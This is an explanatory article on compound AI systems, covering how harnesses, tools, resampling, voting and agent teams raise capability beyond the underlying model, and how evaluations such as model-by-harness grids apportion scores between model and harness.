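# Compound AI systems as a unit of capability distinct from the underlying model

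## What is a compound AI system?

A compound AI system combines one or more AI models with other components, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or software that calls a model many times and compares the answers. A coding assistant, for example, combines a language model with software that finds the relevant files, makes the edits the model proposes and runs the tests.

A compound AI system can do things that its model, called once, cannot. Yet safety evaluations often describe the model alone, and some laws apply to a model according to how much computation went into training it. It therefore matters in practice whether anyone can measure, forecast and govern a system's capability separately from its model's. The answer depends partly on where the model ends and the system begins, which engineers define in several ways.

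### Model, harness and system

A model is a trained neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on the input and on billions of stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A language model takes text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. A small program picks a continuation, appends it to the text, and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The network cannot open a file or run a program, and it retains nothing between calls.

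The harness, which many engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs the tool calls in the output, keeps state between calls and controls when to retry or stop. If M is the model and H is the harness, H[M] is the whole system. H′[M] is the same model in a different harness, and H[M′] is a different model in the same harness.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses for coding agents, about four million lines in all, and defines the harness as everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets a stricter test. Under its definition, a harness must run a loop in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. It must also give the model tools that can change something in the outside world, select the model's input according to the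 task, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. An editor's autocomplete fails this test, and so does a fixed pipeline that always retrieves, generates and formats in that order.

De Macedo's definition suits coding agents, but the broad sense is more useful for a question about capability, because a fixed procedure that samples many answers and keeps the best can beat a single call. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) applies the broad sense even to a bare prompt and response, which has a trivial harness in the code that formats the input and displays the reply. If that is right, nobody ever observes M by itself, and what people call the model's performance is the performance of H₀[M], where H₀ is the thinnest harness available.

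### One bug, handled twice

Suppose an invoicing program wrongly charges a late fee to customers who pay on the due date. A developer describes the problem to a language model and asks for a fix. If the model is called only once, it has just that description to work from. It can suggest that the code somewhere compares dates with "on or after" where it should use "after", and it can write a corrected line, but it has to guess the function and variable names. The answer gets much better if the developer pastes in the right file, but then the developer has to find that file, apply the change and test it.

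When the same model runs in a harness, the harness builds an input from the bug report, some standing instructions and a list of tools, which are actions the model can request by writing a command in a set format. The model's first output is a request to search the code for "late fee". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the input for the next call. This step is called retrieval, and it is usually simple in coding systems. The eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined all match text and file names, and none searches code by vector embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers.

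On the next call, the model requests the file that the search found, and on the following call it outputs an edit. The harness applies the edit inside a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine, and runs the project's tests. The tests are the verifier, the component that checks whether a proposed answer is right. One test fails because the code that sends reminder emails relied on the old comparison. The harness appends the error message and calls the model again. The second edit fixes both places, the tests pass and the harness stops. The open-source coding tool Aider works much like this, feeding test failures and other errors back to the model up to three times by default.

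The system also has state, which is the growing record of requests and results, and context management, which chooses the parts of that record that go into the next input. A cap on steps or on cost keeps the loop from running forever. The research harness mini-SWE-agent does this in roughly 100 lines of code, with one tool (a command line), a list of messages and a loop. Its reported scores are in the same range as those of far larger harnesses, though the figures come from different models and dates.

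The model's weights were the same in both versions of the story. In the second, the model received information that the developer had not supplied, and a test caught its first mistake. If the tests had been poor, the system would have stopped just as quickly on a wrong fix.

### Tokens, compute and benchmark scores

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Tokens are the usual measure of how much work a system has done.

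Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to set the weights. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer does this computation once. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the finished model, roughly two per weight for each token, and it grows with every call that a harness makes.

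The amount of computation can be large. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its agents wrote roughly 6 billion tokens to produce the proof, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). Writing that many tokens with the imaginary model above would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which is six million times the computation needed for a 1,000-token answer but one five-thousandth of the computation used in training.

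A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them, and a score is usually the share of tasks solved. For example, SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, which the AI has to resolve from start to finish. (Its marking software is also called a "harness", but it grades the agent's work after the agent has finished.) Leaderboards often list scores under the name of a model, but each score belongs to some H[M].

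### The Berkeley post

The term "compound AI system" comes from *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an early 2024 blog post from Berkeley's AI research group. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined such a system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which may be repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools. They used "model" to mean only a statistical model, such as a network that predicts the next token. They observed that compound systems were setting more and more of the records.

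One example is Google's AlphaCode 2, built for programming contests. It generates up to a million candidate programs for each problem, runs them, discards those that fail, groups the rest and scores them with another model. It matched the 85th percentile of human contestants.

In a second example, the same model was tested with two different procedures. When Google launched its Gemini model, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Google had sampled 32 worked answers to each question and taken the most common choice if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used an answer produced without the working. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4% with a simpler method, which puts five solved examples in the prompt. Gemini scored 83.7% with that method. So Gemini scored above or below GPT-4's 86.4% depending on the procedure, and a reader who saw only the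 two headline numbers would have credited the whole difference to the model.

Zaharia and colleagues gave four reasons to expect compound systems to remain important. First, improving the system can bring a better return on effort than further training. In their hypothetical example, tripling the training budget of a model that solves 30% of coding contest problems might raise that to 35%, while sampling many programs and testing each might raise it to 80%. AlphaCode gave these figures some support. Second, a model's training data are fixed, so recent information, or information private to one user, has to come from outside. Third, developers can control a system more tightly than a network, for example by filtering its outputs or attaching citations. Fourth, a model has a roughly fixed cost and quality per call, while some users want something cheaper and others would gladly pay several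 dollars for a correct legal opinion.

The argument about control would hold even if systems were no more capable than the models inside them. The other three arguments concern capability directly. Of these, the one about price has held up especially well, since it amounts to a prediction that people would find ways to use far more computation on one question than a single model call allows.

Later definitions differ slightly from the Berkeley one. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the term as an umbrella for multi-agent systems, language model pipelines and language model programs, which researchers had been naming separately. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) requires "explicit control logic" that determines which component handles an input and what context that component receives. Zaharia and colleagues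 had left open whether ordinary code or a model should control the system.

In most of today's prominent systems, a model controls much of what the system does. An agent is a system in which the model's output repeatedly selects the next action until the task is done. All the major model developers now ship a harness for coding agents, and the largest results come from teams of agents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Whether the equations can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours and up to 10,000 agents. Groups of agents tried different approaches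 while OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between groups, so the arrangement that found the proof included people as well as software. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), credits "an internal OpenAI system" in one paragraph and an internal model in another.

A team of agents can also run on more than one model. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents from several model families that worked without a coordinator, shared a research literature they created, and found new results on five mathematical problems. The notation for such a team becomes H[M₁, M₂, …].

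Anthropic's work on Fermat's theorem illustrates how a harness can contribute. Martin reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. They recovered after moving to a platform that kept a shared graph of which statements still needed proof. In a second run, published in November, 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours using a general-purpose database and a shared code repository instead of that platform. Comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, because the second used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas already proved in the first. The Berkeley forecast that records would come from systems has held up, but record-setting runs are a poor guide to how much the harness contributed.

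### Where the boundary is hard to draw

Anything that can change while the model's weights stay fixed belongs to the system, including the prompt, the tools, the number of calls and the time limit. Further training produces a new model. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) similarly excludes pretraining and fine-tuning from compound systems unless a developer combines the network with something else. This rule settles most disputes about what belongs to the model and what belongs to the system, but it is harder to apply to three kinds of product.

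Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Under the Berkeley definition, a model that does this in one long call is still just a model, but if a developer spends the same number of tokens on 32 short answers and a vote, the result is a compound system. That is an odd place for a boundary if capability is what matters. Drawing the boundary at the weights divides the case differently. Training put the skill of reasoning usefully at length into the weights, so that skill belongs to the model. The amount of reasoning can change without any change to the weights, so it belongs to the system. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), for example, treats reasoning effort as something for customers to tune. Anyone who publishes a score for "the model" has therefore chosen how much it reasons.

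Even a single model call counts as a system under this definition, because it comes with settings. That makes the definition too broad, but the drawback is small. We can ask which H surrounded M during the measurement instead of whether something is a model or a system.

Routers raise a different difficulty. Most users would have called GPT-5 a model, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described it as a "unified system" made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them, and said OpenAI planned to merge these abilities into one model later. The router could choose a different model for each message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI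 Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. This sent free users' hard questions to a weaker reasoner without requiring OpenAI to retrain a model.

So far, the rule correctly assigns the routing to the system. But OpenAI also trained the router, and kept updating it on signals such as how often users switched models by hand. "Hold the weights fixed" therefore has to specify which weights. If the question is about the two language models, the router is part of H, even though it has learned parameters. If the question is about the product as sold on a given day, the router's weights stay fixed along with those of the two models.

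A model's capability is hardest to separate from the system's when the model was trained inside the harness it now runs in. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a training method, tried on a model with 8 billion weights, in which the model learns both to solve tasks and to edit the harness, so the weights and the harness change together. An earlier method, Meta-Harness, uses a separate, stronger model to search for a better harness and leaves the working model unchanged, so any gain can be credited to the system. Gains can't be attributed this way while joint training is running. Once it ends, an experimenter can freeze the weights, move the model to another harness, and measure how far its score falls. Part of the drop may come from losing good tools, and part from the model being used to those particular tools. The second part is an interaction effect that can't be credited to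 the model or the harness alone.

Milder versions of this are common in commercial products. Barbaste and colleagues found in the source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that OpenAI adjusts the agent's prompts, reasoning levels and tool modes for each new model. An experimenter who runs an older model with the newer model's settings is testing a combination that nobody would ship, and the score reflects both how good the model and settings are and how well they fit together.

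## How can a system do more than the model inside it?

The harness in the late-fee example changed what the model had to read, which steps it had to get right unaided, and how many attempts it got. With simple assumptions, we can roughly estimate most of these gains and see their limits.

### Facts, exact steps and repairs

Retrieval is the clearest case. It supplies facts that the model lacks, if the search finds them. If the programmers had called the late fee a "surcharge", a text search for "late fee" would have found nothing, and the model would have gone back to guessing. Retrieval also doesn't help much when the model already has the facts but reasons badly from them.

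Tools matter most in long chains of work. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the model finishes correctly with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a calculator or a compiler does 15 of the steps without error, the model has only five left, and the probability rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. But a tool carries out whatever request it receives, so the model can still cause an error by giving a calculator the wrong sum.

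Feedback can lower the same 5% chance of error per step. If a check after every step catches four errors in five, and the model repairs every error caught, the chance of a surviving error falls to 1% per step. The model still does all 20 steps itself, but the whole task now succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). This estimate is optimistic, since few tasks offer a good check at every step and repairs can fail.

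When models improve after feedback, the feedback may not be the only cause. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 fairly small models in teams of up to 30 copies, letting each copy revise its answer after reading its teammates' answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of five-copy teams from 34% to 62%. Yet the gain was almost the same when a copy had one teammate (26.5 points) as when it had 29 (26.6 points). The prompt had also required an answer before any explanation, and a lone copy gained 12.4 points when given five times the token budget. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion probably came from having more room to reason.

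Feedback also misses mistakes that the checker shares. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a protocol for economic theory in which a verifier attacks a proposer's claims. It warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both shared the flaw.

### Trying again

Suppose a system makes k independent attempts at a problem, using a model that solves it with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call this probability coverage. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, coverage is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The model is right one time in five, but the system would usually have a correct answer among its ten attempts.

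The formula holds for a single problem with its own p, but it badly overstates coverage when p is an average over many problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The model's average success rate is 27%, which would give 96% coverage after ten tries if every problem were equally hard. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most of the extra tries go to problems the model has already solved or will almost never solve.

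The system also has to pick the right answer from its attempts. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer accepted. If each attempt is right with probability p = 0.2, it is right and accepted with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. So the first accepted answer is right with probability 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%.

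That fraction does not depend on the number of attempts. More attempts only make it less likely that nothing passes. Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a right answer within k attempts is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ), where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted (here 0.19) and s is the chance that it is accepted at all (0.27). After ten attempts the chance is 67%, compared with coverage of 89%, and it never exceeds 70%.

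A better verifier raises the ceiling, but how much depends heavily on which errors it stops making. Accepting every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 70% to 71%, while accepting 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 96%. A proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no wrong answers, which is probably one reason mathematics has suited these systems so well.

The ceiling also falls as problems get harder. With the same verifier and p = 0.02, the first accepted answer is right only 16% of the time. An answer that passes after many failures therefore deserves less trust than one that passes at once, because the failures suggest that the problem is hard. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programs checked by human-written tests. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false positives made up a larger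 share of the programs that passed on the harder ones. Once wrong programs carried a penalty, further attempts soon brought diminishing and then negative returns. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect mathematically, showing that the more samples it takes to get a passing answer, the more likely that answer is to be false.

A verifier's error rate depends partly on the model whose work it checks. Iyengar took programs written for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, and compared the results of the original tests with those of a more thorough set. The original tests let through 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models presumably make subtler mistakes. Upgrading the model without changing the harness may therefore make the harness's checks less reliable.

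Language models also serve as verifiers, but combining more of their judgments does not reliably improve results. In data that Iyengar examined, a third of 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single call made almost no difference on those problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it improved results by up to 4.8 points, because fewer of the wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges.

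### Voting and shared mistakes

Many questions have no test that can check an answer, and the usual substitute is to count votes. The argument for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose 11 voters choose between two options, and each is independently right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which has a binomial probability of about 75%. With 101 such voters, the probability is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting then lowers accuracy, and a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time.

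Votes from repeated calls to one model are correlated, so they steady the result less than independent votes would. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where N is the number of votes, p is the probability that each is correct, and ρ is the average correlation between any two. The variance for independent votes is p(1 − p)/N, so N correlated votes are worth only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 votes. At that correlation, even a million attempts would count as only about 3.3. The paper also tested giving each voter a different reasoning strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases, in a mathematics competition, and rejected it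 as a remedy.

According to Fortuna and Bertalanič, as more copies of a model vote on a question, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong. In their experiments, the chance that at least one of 30 copies was right was 5 to 20 percentage points higher than a single copy's accuracy, but voting captured almost none of that difference.

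Voting has done much better elsewhere. On Iyengar's mathematics problems, it raised the small Llama model's accuracy from 27% to about 43%, though coverage reached 98%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which produced those recorded attempts, found that the right answer to many problems turns up too rarely to win the vote. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that an early experiment with voting raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points. Voting probably helped more in these cases because the models wrote out their working, whereas most of the models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested had to answer first. Long solutions can go wrong at different points, so the wrong answers vary while the right ones still agree.

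Using different models only partly reduces shared errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers that might repeat popular misconceptions. They estimated how far any two voters' errors stem from a common cause, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for clones. Repeated samples from one model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Open-weight models from different families still averaged about 0.6.

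Li and Hai also derive the majority's accuracy for an unlimited number of such voters. If every pair has the same correlation ρ on this scale, the majority is right with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 63%. No number of these voters could reach the 75% that eleven independent voters would.

A majority vote among models can even do worse than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

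### When merging copies of one model adds something

Voting chooses among existing answers, but a system can also merge answers into one that no copy of the model wrote. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) gives a theory of when that helps. It describes an output as a list of non-negative numbers, each measuring how strongly the output has some characteristic. For a reading list, the numbers might be the shares of papers on different topics.

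In the theory, the system's designer faces two limits. The first is the model's capability, expressed as inequalities between the numbers. For example, the model cannot supply relevant papers without some irrelevant ones. The second is prompting, because a prompt can reward only coarse features that blend several characteristics, such as "economics" when the designer wants macroeconomics. Each copy of the model gets a reward and a budget, and returns the feasible output that scores highest. An output is "elicitable" if some reward and budget would make a single copy return it. Merging outputs adds power when each of them is elicitable but the merged result is not.

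Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that this can happen only through three mechanisms, which small examples with three characteristics make clear.

*Feasibility expansion* gets a system past a limit on what its model can produce. Suppose each output is written as (x₁, x₂, x₃), where the designer wants x₃, the other two are different kinds of junk, and the model cannot produce more x₃ than junk. One prompt yields (1, 0, 1) and another yields (0, 1, 1). Keeping only what the two outputs share leaves (0, 0, 1), which no copy of the model could have produced alone.

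*Support expansion* helps when a prompt is too coarse to specify the output the designer wants. This time the model has no capability limits, and the designer wants equal parts of x₁ and x₂. One unit of x₁ or x₂ scores 1 on its own feature only, while one unit of x₃ scores 0.6 on both. A prompt that rewards both features equally returns x₃, because an even mixture of x₁ and x₂ scores only 0.5 on each. The designer can instead prompt one copy of the model for x₁ and another for x₂, then average the results.

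*Binding-set contraction* uses a limit on what the model can produce to the designer's advantage. Suppose the designer wants x₃ alone, but x₃ counts only 0.2 towards each feature, so every prompt favours x₁ or x₂. Suppose also that the model can't produce x₁ or x₂ without at least as much x₃. Rewarding one feature then yields (1, 0, 1), rewarding the other yields (0, 1, 1), and the overlap is again (0, 0, 1). The model could already produce that output, but no prompt would elicit it.

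A merger that uses none of these mechanisms adds nothing, however good the prompting is, and using one is not always enough. For example, merging (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1) covers more characteristics than any ingredient does, but it still gains nothing because the result must also differ from its ingredients by a certain margin, and here it doesn't. If a model had no capability limits, keeping only what its copies agree on would never help, but combining their separate contributions still could.

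Only feasibility expansion adds a capability that belongs to the system, because it yields an output that the model could not produce alone. The other two mechanisms recover outputs that a more precise prompt might have drawn from a single copy of the model, so they are a form of elicitation. In an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the target was a list of papers on both complexity theory and macroeconomics, but prompts could name only "computer science theory" and "economics". Merging two lists gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, while the closest result from a single prompt was 74% and 0%. Once the prompt could name the narrower topics, one call produced 52% and 51%.

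The theory assumes that each copy always returns its best-scoring output, so asking the same question ten times would give the same answer ten times. It therefore doesn't account for any of the gains from repeated attempts described by the 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ formula.

### Dividing the work

A team of agents can also split a task into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. A decentralized team debates until it reaches agreement. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between agents.

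The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in a total of 260 combinations. They held the prompts and tools constant and matched the total reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial, so adding agents split the same budget among more of them. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

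| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralized | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralized | −35%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralized | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralized |
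| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

Financial analysis splits naturally among agents. One can read the regulatory news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. The work in PlanCraft doesn't divide this way. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object in three turns. A centralized team gave the lookup to one agent, had a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Their messages to each other used up tokens needed for the task. Averaged over all the benchmarks and team types, the effect of using a team was −0.3%.

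Kim and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from these results that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 94% of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but the statistics behind it are weaker than the paper suggests. The threshold is a ratio of two regression coefficients, and one of them, the effect of the number of agents, is indistinguishable from zero. The result that holds up under the stricter checks is that teams score well on the same tasks as single agents, which is a different and less surprising claim. Six benchmarks are also too few to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effects of a task's other features. PlanCraft, for instance, is above the threshold but is also strictly sequential.

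The evidence that task structure matters is more convincing, because the differences are large and can be explained from records of what the agents did. Exact scores were harder to predict. A regression using only the model's strength, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, and adding all the measures of coordination raised that to just 37.3%. The full regression was more useful for ranking, and picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

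Larger teams of agents use more computation because the agents have to communicate. In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of reasoning turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent in web development was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that, though the team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent doesn't necessarily build the best website.

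Neither result sets a general limit on team size. Four agents sharing 4,800 tokens get about 1,200 each, which is roughly 900 words for all of an agent's reasoning and messages. Anthropic's agents wrote more than a million times that total in proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Google's experiment shows that splitting a small budget often hurts performance, but it doesn't show how a team performs when each new agent adds its own budget.

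## How can the model's share of a score be separated from the system's?

Every score belongs to some H[M], so one score can't show how much the model contributed. An evaluator has to change the model or the harness and run the tasks again. There are several ways to do this, and they measure different things.

### Four evaluation designs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new model would fix its software better than the one it uses now. The simplest test is to run both models in the same harness. SWE-bench has a leaderboard of language models that runs each one in mini-SWE-agent, without tuning the setup for higher scores.

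This shows which model does better in that harness, but the result may not hold in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran two coding models, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Devstral-2 led by 32 points in a minimal harness (63.5% to 31.4%), but by only half a point in R2E-Gym (34.9% to 34.4%), the harness in which DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it.

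Standard harnesses also change over time. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because the model requests actions differently in each. Epoch AI's notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* results list a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026.

A crossed grid runs every model in every harness. It shows whether models keep their ranking when the harness changes, and is the only one of the four designs that measures the interaction between model and harness. It also takes many runs. Even five models in five harnesses, with three repeats each, require 75 runs of the whole benchmark.

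In an elicitation test, the evaluator looks for the best result each model can achieve, trying different prompts, tools and harnesses instead of holding them constant across models. Britain's AI Security Institute gives its testers a checklist for doing this. The design suits questions about danger because a determined user will not stop at the default settings. A high score proves that the capability exists, but a low score may only mean that nobody has found the right setup. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

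An evaluator can also take elicitation too far by adjusting the prompt until it happens to suit the test questions. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, suggests tuning on about 70–80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

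Finally, the company could test the finished products. If it is choosing between two coding assistants, this is the test it needs, and it doesn't have to know which part of the better one accounts for the higher score. But the results could badly mislead the company if it plans to put the new model into its own harness.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the leading products to assess frontier capability. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither test shows how much of a score comes from the model. Measuring that requires a grid of results, with each model run in each harness.

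### Nine scores, split three ways

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the model when models of similar strength work on long tasks. To test this, they ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 each in three harnesses. Each of the nine pairings attempted the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

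The minimal harness, H₁, gives the model its whole history and raw error messages, and does not retry failed tool calls. H₂ summarises older steps, offers fewer tools, explains errors in a fixed format and retries failed calls. H₃ adds a check after every step, detects repeated actions and contradictions, validates the final output and can return to an earlier saved state.

The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs:

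| Model | H₁ (minimal) | H₂ (improved) | H₃ (full) | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Each score is the sum of four parts:

score(M, H) = μ + α_M + β_H + γ_MH

Here μ is the average of all nine scores, α_M is the model's average minus μ, and β_H is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction, γ_MH, is the rest of the score. For Kimi K2.6 in H₂, the first three parts give 58.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 57.1. The actual score was 59.0, so the interaction is +1.9.

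The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from μ. In a complete grid the variances of the parts add up exactly. In squared percentage points, they are:

19.04 (total) = 16.67 (harness) + 0.56 (model) + 1.81 (interaction)

So the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. Each cell of the table holds only one number, so the interaction can't be separated from noise, and the 9% includes both.

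Zhang and colleagues report a different figure, a 7.8 to 1 ratio of harness variance to model variance. They averaged the variances along the three models' rows to get a harness variance of 18.48, and averaged the variances down the harnesses' columns to get a model variance of 2.37.

Both averages include the interaction. The scores in GLM-5.1's row vary with both β_H and γ_MH, because changing the harness also changes the pairing. Moving down a column changes the pairing too. The first average is therefore 16.67 + 1.81 and the second is 0.56 + 1.81. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that the averages add up this way for any complete grid with equal numbers of runs.

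About three quarters of the published model variance is thus interaction. Removing the interaction from both figures would make the ratio about 30 to 1. As a description of these nine scores, 7.8 to 1 overstates how much the models differed on average.

### How far the result carries

The models differed so little partly because Zhang and colleagues chose closely matched ones. On a public coding leaderboard in April 2026, the three scored 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. Models that are nearly tied will produce little model variance with any harness. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the model's share would have been 85% instead of 3%, even though every harness would have improved every model by exactly as much as before.

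Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to comparable models, so the selection is legitimate, but it makes the claim much easier to satisfy. They also acknowledge that a leaderboard is an awkward way to show that models are comparable, because its scores depend on harnesses too.

The choice of harnesses pushes the result in the same direction, because H₁ is deliberately bare and a wider range of harnesses produces more harness variance. Leaving out H₁ reduces the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3 and the harness's share from 88% to 71%. The harness still matters most, but how much more it matters depends heavily on whether anyone would really use H₁. Some people would use something like it, since mini-SWE-agent is also very simple.

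With five open-weight models and five harnesses on medical tasks, Wang and colleagues attributed 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to the interaction between them and 18% to differences between repeated runs. The two results don't contradict each other, because shares of variance describe only the particular set of models and harnesses tested.

The tasks are also a slightly odd test of a claim about long work, because 91 of the 100 would take a person less than an hour, according to SWE-bench's difficulty labels.

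The scores are also subject to sampling error. A system that solves 58% of tasks in general will score between about 53% and 63% on most random samples of 100, since the standard error is 4.9 points. Using the same tasks for every model reduces the error in comparisons between them, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. But if two equally good models get different results on 15 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores still has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The largest gap between models in the grid is 3 points in H₁, 2.5 in H₂ and 5 in H₃.

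On the same assumption, three equally good models would show an average variance of about 5 within a harness from the luck of which tasks came up. The grid's average is only 2.37, so these data can't show that the three models differ at all. There is stronger evidence for an effect of the harness, as the average score rose by 10 points from H₁ to H₃ and all three models improved at both steps. But small grids can make harness effects look dramatic too. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a swing of 27 points amounts to four tasks out of 15.

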